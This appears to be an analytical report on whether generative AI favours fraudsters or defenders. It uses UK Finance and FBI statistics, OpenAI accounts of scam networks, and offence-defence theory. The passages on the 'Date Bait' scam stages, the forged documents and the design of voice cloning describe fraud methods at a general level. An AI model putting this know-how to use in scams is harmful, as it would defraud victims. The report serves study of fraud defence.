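# Measuring whether generative AI helps fraudsters or defenders more

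## Fraud types, generative tools and who uses them

Fraud is taking money or property by deception. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, speech, images or video, can make deception easier by writing fluent messages in languages the sender does not speak, imitating a particular person's voice and forging official documents. Banks, online platforms and ordinary people also use generative models to recognise and investigate fraud. Which side gains more is hard to measure, partly because fraud was a large industry before these models existed, and partly because banks had already been using other kinds of AI against it for years.

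### Kinds of fraud

British banks classify payment fraud by who makes the payment. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, separates unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into making it. It further divides APP fraud by whether the victim paid the person they meant to pay.

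| Kind of fraud | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | A criminal spends from someone else's account without consent | A thief buys a television online with stolen card details |
| Account takeover (a form of unauthorised fraud) | A criminal gains control of another person's genuine account | A thief logs in with a customer's password, changes the contact details and empties the account |
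| APP fraud: malicious redirection | The victim means to pay a genuine payee, but the money goes to a criminal | A house buyer sends the deposit to an account number in an email that only appears to come from the solicitor |
| APP fraud: malicious payee | The victim pays the intended recipient, who turns out to be a fraudster | A shopper transfers money for a phone that the seller never had |
| Synthetic-identity fraud | A criminal opens accounts or borrows as a person who does not exist | An applicant attaches an invented name to a real social security number, gets a credit card and never repays |

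Deception plays a part in fraud across the whole table. A caller may persuade a customer to read out a one-time passcode, then use it to load the customer's card into a digital wallet. Although the customer was deceived, the loss counts as unauthorised because the criminal made the payment. A tool that helps criminals deceive people could therefore increase total losses from either authorised or unauthorised fraud.

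The two types of APP fraud, redirection and malicious payee, tend to suit different generative tools. Redirection covers fake invoices, fraudsters posing as a company's chief executive, and impersonation of police, bank staff or others. Malicious payees run purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. Banks can catch some redirection by checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the name the customer typed. As UK Finance points out, that check does little against an investment scam, since the victim believes in the payee and tends to ignore warnings, and the first payments are often too small to look odd. Voice cloning mostly suits redirection because it borrows the identity of someone the victim already trusts, while a patient, fluent chat persona suits malicious payee scams.

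Synthetic identities, which blend real and invented details, do not fit neatly into this scheme. If a criminal opens an account in a real person's name, that person may eventually find the debt and complain, but with a synthetic identity there may be no one to complain.

### One scam, from advert to laundered money

OpenAI divides scams into a "ping" (first contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, call nearly the same stages hook, line and sinker, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. A network OpenAI named "Date Bait" shows this sequence in unusual detail. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concludes that the network very likely originated in Cambodia, and relies mainly on what the scammers typed into its models.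 Those inputs suggest that the network targeted hundreds of people at a time, a figure OpenAI could not verify.

The scammers began by advertising an invented dating and escort club, "Klub Romantis". ChatGPT wrote the copy, and the network ran it as paid social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and passed the man on to Telegram, a messaging app. The platform's advertising system, rather than generative AI, found the men, and OpenAI judged the targeted adverts a key driver of engagement. Other gangs reach victims through SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of phone cards and can send calls and texts in bulk without a generative model. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's cybercrime assessment, describes one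 ring with 1,200 such devices and 40,000 cards, whose service was behind more than 49 million online accounts.

The simplest defence at this first stage is to paste a suspicious message into a chatbot and ask what it is. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes an investigator who did this with a text from supposed TikTok recruiters, which ChatGPT correctly identified as a scam. Platforms can also screen adverts before anyone sees them. In a UK Finance trial with a large platform, intelligence from the banks raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30 per cent, but that gain came from sharing data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of generative models.

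Scammers next build trust with their targets. On Telegram, Date Bait's human workers used ChatGPT alongside automated replies. They steered targets to fake dating sites with a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating imaginary clients on their prizes, then handed each man to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate manipulative messages. First contact and trust-building are labour-intensive, and occupied 87 per cent of staff in one Myanmar division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped. From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations. Workers used it to polish rough drafts, translate into languages they did not know, and draft replies from the victim's chat history. The compounds used face-swapping software for the occasional video calls that suspicious victims demanded. Insiders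 had not seen models run the whole conversation unaided, and said this was because trafficked workers still cost less than model access.

Fraudsters also forge documents at this stage. A second Cambodian network, which posed as law firms recovering money for earlier fraud victims, used ChatGPT to produce fake attorney registrations and a New York bar association membership card. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes forged passports, legal notices and a mock cryptocurrency trading screen from a third network. Defenders can screen calls and messages. FedPayments Improvement's *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI*, an article from a Federal Reserve programme for the payments industry, suggests that bank call centres compare a caller's voice and answers with what they know of the customer and assign a risk score before an agent picks up. It also suggests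 using language models to flag messages whose wording suggests a scam.

Then the scammers take the money. Date Bait's mentors set victims a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment than the last by bank transfer or digital wallet, for things such as a VIP card or a hotel deposit. Staff had ChatGPT compile daily reports that gave every target a "kill" value, the sum to aim for in a final extraction. Once a victim had sent all they could, the scammers blocked them. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described a stricter division of labour. Junior workers had to pass the victim to senior specialists when it was time to take the money, because a mistake could waste weeks of grooming.

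The bank has its best chance to intervene at this stage. Software can score a payment before the money leaves, and the bank can pause or block it. A person then has to review each alert, and a generative model can help by summarising the case. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, imagine a regional bank that receives 800 alerts a day, about 90 per cent of them false alarms, and spends 15 minutes on each. If an AI assistant halved the number needing manual review and cut the time for each to nine minutes, the daily workload would fall from 200 hours to 60. This hypothetical example describes a saving in staff time, and whether the bank stops more fraud depends on how investigators use the time saved.

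OpenAI's account of Date Bait ends with the payment. After a payment, according to Europol, criminals keep opening new accounts at app-based banks, where sign-up is quick, and hide cryptocurrency by pooling it with other people's coins or moving it between blockchains. Most of this is ordinary money laundering, but generative models might help criminals get a false customer through the identity check with a forged document or a deepfake (synthetic or altered audio, image or video of a person). Banks respond by tracing links between accounts and alerting the receiving bank in time to freeze funds. They can also use generative models to produce artificial examples of fraud, so that they can train detection software without exposing real customers' records.

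### How voice cloning works

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. *Voice Cloning* (2021), an early paper on the technique, describes a three-part design. A speaker encoder turns a few seconds of speech into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that characterises the voice. A synthesizer uses the embedding and any written text to predict a spectrogram, a chart of the speech's energy at each frequency over time. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into sound. Because the synthesizer has been trained on many speakers, it can use a new speaker's embedding without further training. Once the operator has supplied the recording, they can generate speech in that voice by typing the words.

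Many newer systems skip the spectrogram and predict compressed codes for the sound itself, much as a language model predicts words. They can copy a target voice from an embedding alone, which needs no transcript, or from the recording and its transcript, which the model continues in the same voice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that offers both methods. Its developers say the second preserves rhythm and intonation better, but it is fragile with very short samples. When Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, put one wrong word into a three-word transcript, their check flagged 65 per cent of the resulting clips for signs of repeated or invented speech. The rate fell below 20 per cent for transcripts of more than eight words.

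Current tools need very little audio to clone a voice. The Qwen Team advertises a model that needs three seconds and starts speaking about a tenth of a second after it receives text, which is fast enough for a live call. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) trained their model on reference clips of 1 to 60 seconds. It can reduce a voice to 192 numbers and runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot withdraw them. *X-Voice* (2026) describes another openly released model that makes a cloned voice speak 30 languages. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) adds cloning from a short recording to a system that generates video with sound.

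Three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice, but the clone may not be convincing. Baroudi and colleagues played listeners pairs of clips from business meetings, one real and one cloned, and asked which was real. Listeners chose the Qwen clone in 27 per cent of pairs when the model had the recording and transcript, and in 36 per cent when it had only the embedding. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They chose clones from three other open tools in 9 per cent of pairs at most. The study had only three listeners, who noticed missing background noise, an oddly steady pace and flat emotion. It is unclear how these results apply to a phone call, where a victim has no genuine recording to compare and may be frightened, but may also know the real voice well.

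### Generative and predictive models

Much of what banks call AI is not generative. A predictive fraud model calculates a risk score for a transaction, login or application from facts such as the amount, the device and the history of the receiving account. Banks train the model on past cases known to be fraudulent or genuine, then choose the score at which to block a payment or ask questions. According to FedPayments Improvement, fixed rules came first, followed by predictive models and then graph analytics, which maps the links between people and accounts. Generative models came last and work alongside the earlier tools.

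The distinction matters whenever a bank or vendor announces how much fraud its AI has stopped. UK Finance reports that British card issuers prevented £986 million of card fraud in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and £1.33 billion in 2025. Most of that capacity predates generative models, and even the increase may reflect more attempted fraud, better scoring or new data. There is much less evidence of how much fraud generative models prevent. The Federal Reserve article mostly lists things such models "can" do. It also cites a KPMG survey in which 76 per cent of institutions named fraud as their most valuable use for generative AI, which shows interest but doesn't measure money saved.

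The labels also overlap in practice. The same article classifies voiceprint checks and alert ranking as generative AI, although both are essentially scoring tasks. And if a generative model produces the artificial cases that make a predictive model more accurate, both models contribute to the result. To measure the generative model's contribution, a bank would have to compare the predictive model's results with and without the artificial data.

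### Who defends and who pays

Banks see the payment, but usually late. Card networks supply some of the risk scoring. Mastercard, for instance, sends banks a live risk signal before a transfer goes through. Telecoms firms can block calls and texts or warn a bank of a problem on a customer's line. Social media companies control the adverts and accounts through which many scams begin. AI companies can ban users, often after a tip from another firm. WhatsApp, for example, alerted OpenAI to one of the Cambodian networks. The customer is the last defender before an APP payment, but the criminal has already spent weeks preparing them.

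The cost falls unevenly across these groups. In Britain, banks refund almost all unauthorised card fraud. Since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse many APP victims, up to £85,000, if the payment went between UK accounts and the victim is an individual, a very small business or a charity. In the first year, banks repaid 88 per cent of the losses covered by those rules. Across all APP fraud in 2025, including payments abroad and payments by larger firms, victims got back about 61 per cent of their losses, but victims of investment scams got back only 48 per cent. When a fraudster borrows under a synthetic identity, the lender usually bears the loss because there is no real borrower to pursue.

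UK Finance complains that banks are the only sector required to reimburse victims, although two-thirds of APP cases start online. It represents the banks and wants other sectors to share the cost, but the gap in incentives is real, because a platform that fails to stop a fraudulent advert has no duty to refund the person who answers it.

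## What an offence-defence balance means for fraud

An offence-defence balance compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. The idea comes from the study of war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978. Jervis wanted to know when one country's efforts to protect itself would threaten its neighbours. Much of his answer depended on whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it has to spend less, countries can protect themselves cheaply and have little reason to invade each other.

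Critics complained that nobody agreed on what the offence-defence balance was and nobody could measure it. In 1998, Glaser and Kaufmann responded in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $3 million army to beat a $1 million army, the ratio is three and defence is cheaper than attack.

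The ratio is harder to use where costs are poorly known. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million. Slayton's 2017 paper, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that each side's gains matter as well as its costs. International Security's short version for policymakers, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the two sides by the benefit each gets minus its costs. Its main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was gathering intelligence about how the centrifuges worked, much of which wasn't stored on any computer. But both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent attacking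 or defending it, so the high cost didn't deter the attack.

On this view, the balance makes sense only for a specific kind of operation between specific adversaries, and the same goes for fraud. A cloned voice on a pensioner's phone and a synthetic identity on a loan application involve different criminals, victims and defences, and a generative model could help the attacker in one case and the defender in the other. In a rough parallel with Stuxnet, imitating a voice may be cheap, but the criminal still has to move the money through accounts that banks can watch.

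### When both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders can both use generative models, so it matters what happens when both improve together. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) observed that using a fixed ratio of attack to defence spending assumes the ratio stays the same as both investments grow. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, then $6 million must just beat $2 million, and there is no reason to expect that. They replaced the ratio with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments.

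Their example from computing concerns undiscovered software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D* and patches them. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it, so the attacker can expect to hold this many usable flaws:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them. If each side finds one, the attacker expects to hold 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if both find all ten. Equal growth in investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better automated tools as equivalent to more investment on both sides, which suggests a hopeful view of AI in which a period of greater risk is followed by safety.

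They list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. They leave phishing and other attacks on people to future work, so the last column here extends their reasoning to fraud.

| Condition | Software flaws | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence at one point defeats the attack there | A patched flaw is useless | Partly true: a bank can refuse a payment, but a customer who trusts the scammer may pay another way |
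| With enough investment, defenders can cover every point | A fixed program has a finite number of flaws | Doubtful: victims, cover stories and accounts keep changing |
| With less investment, attackers find gaps | The defender misses some flaws | True |
| The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere | One usable flaw may be enough | True: total losses are the sum of individual losses |

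Covering every point of attack is the hardest condition to meet in fraud. A software patch protects every copy of the program that installs it, but a warning about a scam protects one person, perhaps for a few months. The payment system looks more promising, because scammers can invent any number of stories but have fewer ways to receive the money, which usually has to reach an account somewhere. If heavy investment ever gives defenders the advantage, it will probably do so at the points where people open accounts and send payments.

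Banks can tighten fraud checks only so far, because the checks also block payments by honest customers. At the extreme, a bank could stop nearly all payment fraud by blocking nearly all payments, including legitimate ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a similar limit for a warship that fires missiles to intercept other missiles. They doubt that it could ever fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way, so they expect that more missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker.

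In the software model, the attacker also does worse if both sides tend to find the same flaws. In fraud, scammers who rely on the same few generative models may produce similar messages, which a bank with access to those models could learn to recognise. But Lohn warns that if many organisations depend on one or two AI systems for protection, a single weakness could expose all of them at once.

### Well-defended and poorly defended targets

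The military theory usually assumes that one government sets the defence budget and suffers any defeat. Fraud has millions of small victims, and the firms best placed to stop a scam, such as the platforms that carry scam adverts, may not bear the losses. No one adds up the costs and chooses the best overall defence.

Criminals can also choose among all these targets. Lohn lists this as one of nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, alongside nine that defenders do. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, and gives no overall verdict. Several of them also apply to fraud. If AI lets scammers make ten times as many attempts, defenders have to cut the success rate of each attempt to a tenth of what it was to keep the number of successful scams from rising. However, more attempts also give defenders more chances to discover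 the phone numbers, accounts and scripts that a gang uses, and they can share what they learn.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that describing a single offence-defence balance misleads most organisations. They distinguish "leading-edge" firms, which spend heavily on security and adapt quickly, from "trailing-edge" firms, which run old software and neglect basic precautions. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19 per cent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Many of these firms escaped attack because attacks took skilled labour that criminals could use more profitably elsewhere. Once AI greatly reduces the labour needed for each extra attack, neglected firms become worthwhile targets. Murphy and Stone expect many such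 firms to improve their defences only after suffering serious damage.

Lohn is more optimistic about small organisations. Large firms already employ skilled security teams, so AI that does some of the same work should most help organisations without such teams. The disagreement is largely about adoption. AI can close the gap only if small organisations use it, and Murphy and Stone's evidence is about organisations that don't use the protections they already have.

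Both papers are about hacking, but the same split seems likely in fraud. A large bank can build generative models into its investigations, while a small lender waits for its software supplier to add them, and many individuals have no protection beyond their own suspicion. National figures could then show a stable balance while poorly protected people become much worse off. Results from a single bank are also hard to interpret, because if it halves its fraud losses, some of the scammers may have moved to its competitors.

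### Ahead now, helped more, ahead later

People who ask whether AI favours fraudsters or defenders may have any of three questions in mind, and each needs different evidence.

Whether fraudsters or defenders are ahead now depends on levels, meaning how much criminals take, how much defenders stop and how much each side spends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that the use of AI in scams is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Even perfect data on levels would not isolate the effect of AI, because fraudsters could have been ahead for decades.

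A new model's effect on the balance between fraudsters and defenders is the difference between what happens with the model and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. If annual losses rise from $100 million to $110 million after a model's release but would have reached $120 million without it, the model helped defenders more, even though losses rose. Researchers cannot observe the $120 million, so they need causal designs to estimate it. Decisions about releasing a model depend on a related quantity, marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Lohn considers the shift in the balance more useful to know than its starting position, because the aim is to move it towards defence wherever it stands today.

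Who gains in the long run depends on how each side adapts. A scammer can try a new tool the day it appears, while a bank has to test it, secure it and satisfy its regulators. But banks may get the best tools first. BCG, a consultancy, estimates that openly available models typically match the leading ones within six to 12 months, and it urges banks to use that head start. This advice is sound only for banks that can put a new model to work before the open models catch up. Lohn adds that because attackers are already fast, defenders may have more to gain from greater speed, especially in rolling out protections that already exist.

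### A scammer's profit

A cost ratio is difficult to estimate for fraud, but a scammer's own accounts are simple enough to write down:

Profit = replies × (share who pay × amount kept per payer − handling cost per reply)

The handling cost is what the scammer spends on talking to each person who replies, including those who never pay. The amount kept is what remains after banks recover what they can and money launderers take their cut. The equation leaves out the cost of sending the first messages and fixed costs such as premises.

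In an illustrative scam, a scammer gets 1,000 replies, spends $20 handling each one and takes $1,000 from each person who pays. Handling costs $20,000 in total, so the scammer needs 20 payers, or 2 per cent of replies, to break even. If the handling cost falls by 90 per cent, to $2 a reply, two payers, or 0.2 per cent, are enough. If 2 per cent still pay, the scammer makes $18,000 instead of breaking even. Defenders who rely on persuading fewer people to pay would have to cut the share who do so tenfold to bring the scam back to break-even.

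Defenders could also reduce the amount the scammer keeps. If warnings reduced the share who pay to 0.5 per cent and faster freezing of accounts reduced the amount kept to $400, the scammer would take an average of $2 per reply and again make no profit. Two moderate improvements at different stages can have the same effect as one enormous improvement.

By the same arithmetic, a mediocre chatbot might be worth using. Suppose it persuades only a quarter as many people as a human scammer, so that 0.5 per cent pay instead of 2 per cent. At $2 a reply and $1,000 a payer, the scam makes a profit of $3,000 on 1,000 replies, whereas the human only broke even. Scammers might therefore profit from a model even if an experiment finds it less convincing than a person.

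The 90 per cent cut follows a projection by BCG, which expects the cost of scams and fraud to fall by at least that much once AI agents can run them without human intervention. BCG also projects that successful fraud could double or more. It does not explain how it reached either figure. The doubling doesn't follow from the cost cut alone, since it also depends on how many more people scammers can reach, how many abandoned schemes become profitable and whether launderers can handle the extra money.

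A 90 per cent saving seems less likely in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied than in call centres with paid staff, because trafficked workers already cost so little.

### Why scammers filter out sceptics

The time it takes to handle replies also helps to explain why some scam emails are absurd. In 2012 the researcher Cormac Herley proposed a model in which scammers deliberately put off sceptical people. A believable message attracts many replies from people who grow suspicious only after the scammer has spent hours on them. An absurd one, such as a story about a prince and a trunk of gold, attracts fewer replies, but a larger share come from people who may pay. Murphy and Stone draw on Herley's work to conclude more broadly that attackers rationally choose the targets most likely to pay.

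An invented example, again with $1,000 from each payer, shows how cheap conversation changes the choice.

| Opening message | Replies | People who pay | Profit at $20 per reply | Profit at $2 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $8,000 |
| Absurd | 100 | 5 | $3,000 | $4,800 |

If each reply costs the scammer $20 to handle, the believable message loses money because the scammer has to talk to 990 people who pay nothing. The absurd message makes a profit because it draws a tenth as many conversations and still gets half as many people to pay. If each reply costs $2, the believable message makes more money, so the scammer switches to it, talks to ten times as many people and robs twice as many.

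If scammers respond in this way, they no longer have a reason to make their opening messages absurd, and the public loses a warning sign. Wasting a scammer's time also becomes a weaker defence. BCG suggests that banks create fake customers to draw out information about scams. A thousand decoy replies would cost the scammer $20,000 at the old handling cost but only $2,000 at the new one, although generative models could also make the decoys cheaper to run.

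Scam compounds that rely on senior specialists to take the money would probably still want to filter out doubters, because those specialists have limited time even if the earlier chat costs almost nothing. But a chatbot could do the filtering during the conversation, after a believable opening had brought more people in.

### What fraud costs defenders

Reported losses are the obvious measure of how defenders are doing, but they leave out much of the cost. A fuller measure is:

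Defender's total cost = losses + prevention spending + cost of wrongly blocked customers

"Defender" here means everyone on the honest side, including victims. When a bank reimburses a customer, the loss moves from the customer to the bank, but defenders' total loss stays the same. BCG points out that scams also leave banks with disputes, complaints and debt-collection work. The costs of handling these belong in the total even when the bank owes no refund.

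Suppose a bank and its customers lose $10 million a year to fraud, the bank spends $4 million on prevention, and wrongly blocked payments cost honest customers $2 million in lost time and missed purchases. The total cost is $16 million. The bank then installs a stricter system. Fraud losses fall to $7 million, but prevention spending and the cost of wrongly blocked payments each rise to $5 million. The bank can report a 30 per cent fall in fraud losses, although the total cost has risen to $17 million. The total may also fall while fraud losses stay the same, for example if a generative model helps investigators clear false alarms faster, which saves defenders money and shortens customers' waits.

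The burden on honest customers is the hardest of the three to measure, because few of them claim compensation from their bank for lost time, such as an hour on hold. Lohn counts inconvenience as one sign of an unfavourable balance, and gives the example of having to remember thirty passwords.

A scammer's profit can rise without increasing the defender's total cost. If a gang replaces its staff with cheaper software and steals the same sums from the same people, its profit rises but its victims are no worse off. The extra profit does harm when it leads the gang to approach more people or attracts new criminals to fraud. How quickly either happens depends on factors outside the profit equation, such as the supply of bank accounts to receive the money and the risk of arrest.

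## What national fraud statistics show

Several countries publish yearly totals of the money people lose to fraud, and Britain also counts some of the fraud that banks stop. These statistics are a sensible place to start because a large enough advantage for either fraudsters or defenders should eventually change how much money criminals take, although the statistics were not designed to measure the effects of generative models.

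### British losses since 2020

UK Finance collects its figures from the records of 35 banks and payment firms, which makes the figures more consistent than totals built from victims' complaints. But they don't include fraud that moves to a firm outside the group.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses | £783.8m | £730.4m | £726.9m | £708.7m | £744.2m | £703.4m |
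| APP losses | £420.7m | £583.2m | £485.2m | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| Total losses | £1.205bn | £1.314bn | £1.212bn | £1.168bn | £1.228bn | £1.280bn |
| Cases with a loss | 3.07m | 3.11m | 2.99m | 2.97m | 3.68m | 4.06m |

Total fraud losses recorded by British banks rose by 6 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Prices rose much faster, so the real value of the losses fell. The rise since 2022 is also about 6 per cent, and ChatGPT came out near the end of that year. Recorded losses have not surged, whatever help generative models have given fraudsters.

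The number of cases grew by a third over the five years. A case is one card or account that lost money, so a person who loses money from two cards counts as two cases. UK Finance excludes failed attempts from the count and does not subtract money that banks later recover.

In 2025 the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. UK Finance's tables have no equivalent figure for APP fraud, where a fluent chatbot or a cloned voice should help criminals most. Prevented APP fraud is harder to count. A cardholder can confirm that a refused payment on a stolen card was fraud, but if a customer abandons a transfer after reading a warning, the bank may never learn whether the payee was a criminal. One partial count comes from the Banking Protocol, under which branch staff call the police when they suspect that a criminal is manipulating a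 customer. It stopped £58.8 million in 2025.

### More card fraud attempted, a smaller share lost

Card fraud has the longest record of both prevented and actual losses. Adding the two gives the value of attempted fraud, and the prevention rate is the share of that value that was prevented.

| Year | Prevented | Lost | Attempted | Prevention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £986.0m | £618.1m | £1,604.1m | 61.5% |
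| 2022 | £974.2m | £556.3m | £1,530.5m | 63.7% |
| 2023 | £1,021.6m | £551.3m | £1,572.9m | 65.0% |
| 2024 | £1,190.6m | £592.5m | £1,783.1m | 66.8% |
| 2025 | £1,333.3m | £594.9m | £1,928.2m | 69.1% |

Between 2023 and 2025, attempted card fraud rose by 23 per cent, while losses rose by only 8 per cent. If banks had stopped the same share in 2025 as in 2023, losses would have been:

£1,928.2m × (£551.3m ÷ £1,572.9m) ≈ £676m

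Actual losses were about £81 million lower. Card fraud has also fallen relative to spending, mostly before ChatGPT was released. For every £100 spent on British cards, criminals took 8.4p in 2016, 6.0p in 2022 and 5.7p in 2025.

On these figures, card defences have more than kept up, but the £81 million cannot be credited to generative AI. Issuers also use predictive fraud models and extra identity checks for online shoppers, often a one-time passcode. UK Finance credits the identity checks with reducing the average loss per case. Across all card fraud, that average fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. The national total combines the effects of all these measures at every bank, without separating out the banks that use generative models.

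It is just as hard to say why attempts rose. UK Finance reports that criminals increasingly talk customers into revealing their passcodes, which a language model or a cloned voice could make easier. Data stolen from a hacked retailer would also lead to more attempts, and criminals can keep using it for years.

Repeated attempts also complicate the calculation. Suppose a thief tries to buy a £400 phone with a stolen card at five shops, and the bank refuses the first four payments but allows the fifth. If the bank counts every refusal, it records £1,600 of prevented fraud and £400 of losses, a prevention rate of 80 per cent, even though the thief got the phone. Software that retries cards faster would raise both attempted fraud and the prevention rate without protecting anyone. If retries have become more common since 2023, the £676 million is too high and defences have improved less than it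 suggests.

The value of fraud that banks prevent can vary erratically. They stopped £550.8 million of cheque fraud in 2019, £12.3 million in 2023 and £107.4 million in 2025. Prevented cheque fraud doubled between 2024 and 2025, and this rise accounted for almost a third of the increase in all prevented unauthorised fraud that year, even though cheques now account for only £4.1 million of losses.

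The burden on cardholders has grown even where losses have not. Card fraud cases rose by 40 per cent, from 2.69 million in 2023 to 3.78 million in 2025. Cardholders who get a refund still have their card cancelled and spend some time on the phone.

### Which scams grew and which shrank

The APP total combines four types of scam that are shrinking with four that are growing.

| Scam type | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
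|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate | £68.8m | £49.5m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| Chief executive | £4.8m | £13.4m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £90.9m | £109.8m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £67.8m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| **All malicious redirection** | **£220.3m** | **£240.5m** | **£160.1m** | **£139.3m** |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £67.0m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
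| Investment | £109.4m | £114.1m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Romance | £17.8m | £31.3m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.2m | £35.3m | £58.4m |
| **All malicious payee** | **£200.5m** | **£244.6m** | **£323.9m** | **£437.2m** |

Since 2022, losses to redirection scams have fallen by 42 per cent and losses to malicious payees have risen by 79 per cent. In 2025, losses to all four types of malicious payee reached their highest level since at least 2020.

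The fall in redirection scams counts against the view that voice cloning has transformed fraud, since a borrowed identity is most useful in these scams. UK Finance attributes the drop in police and bank impersonation to advertising campaigns and to warnings that customers see while making a payment. The fall does not show that cloning is harmless, because cloning may have helped some impersonators while these defences hindered many more. The figures suggest that, in the cases British banks record, any help from cloning has been outweighed by the factors that reduced these scams.

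Losses to chief-executive fraud are weak evidence that AI helps either fraudsters or defenders more. UK Finance calls them a record low in its foreword, although they were lower in 2020. There were only 197 cases in 2025, with an average loss of about £28,000, so a single theft of £5.6 million would have doubled the total.

Generative models might have contributed to the growth in payee scams, for example by writing adverts and keeping up long conversations. UK Finance links the rise in investment scams to fraudulent adverts and social media posts that promise large returns, and the rise in advance-fee scams to deposits for cars and holiday rentals that do not exist. A criminal can advertise such a car with a few copied photographs. Comparing growth between scam types that are more and less exposed to AI is a sensible way to study its effect, but it requires controls that these totals lack.

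Banks also know less than they used to about how scams begin. Cases whose source they could not establish made up 4 per cent of losses in 2022 and 24 per cent in 2025. For these cases, there is no record of whether the scam began with an advert, a call or an email, let alone whether the criminal used a generative model.

Fraud detection vendors disagree about what the British figures mean. In UK Finance's announcement, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch said banks were "winning the fight against traditional fraud" while losses from the manipulation of customers surged. Kamlesh Harry of Nasdaq Verafin took the same figures as a measure of the "technological advantage fraudsters currently enjoy". Frost's description fits the split between card fraud and payee scams. Harry's interpretation may be true, but the rise in losses is not evidence of which technology, if any, caused it.

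Telephone banking is a more direct test of cloned voices, because the criminal has to call a bank and pass as the customer. Losses there fell by 53 per cent in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance credits voice biometrics, which compare a caller's voice with a stored sample, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone. Falling use probably does not explain the whole drop, because cases fell by only 22 per cent while the average loss per case fell from about £4,500 to £2,700, and fewer callers would not obviously make each theft smaller. The figures do not show how many cloned voices the software caught. If a criminal fools the call centre into resetting a password and then empties the account through the app, the loss might be recorded under mobile banking.

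Forged documents should matter most in third-party application fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen or fake documents to open a card account in someone else's name. Losses from this type of fraud roughly halved, from £31.8 million in 2023 to £16.1 million in 2025. This is mildly good news for defenders, but the category covers accounts in real people's names, so the figures are little help in measuring the use of synthetic identities.

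### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

American data come closer to a direct count of AI use in fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, includes an "AI Related" label for the first time. The centre attached it to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 per cent of the million complaints it received and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in losses.

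| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0m | $8,648.6m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3m | $3,046.6m | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $19.5m | $2,134.7m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0m | $929.3m | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6m | $362.9m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1m | $797.9m | 0.9% |

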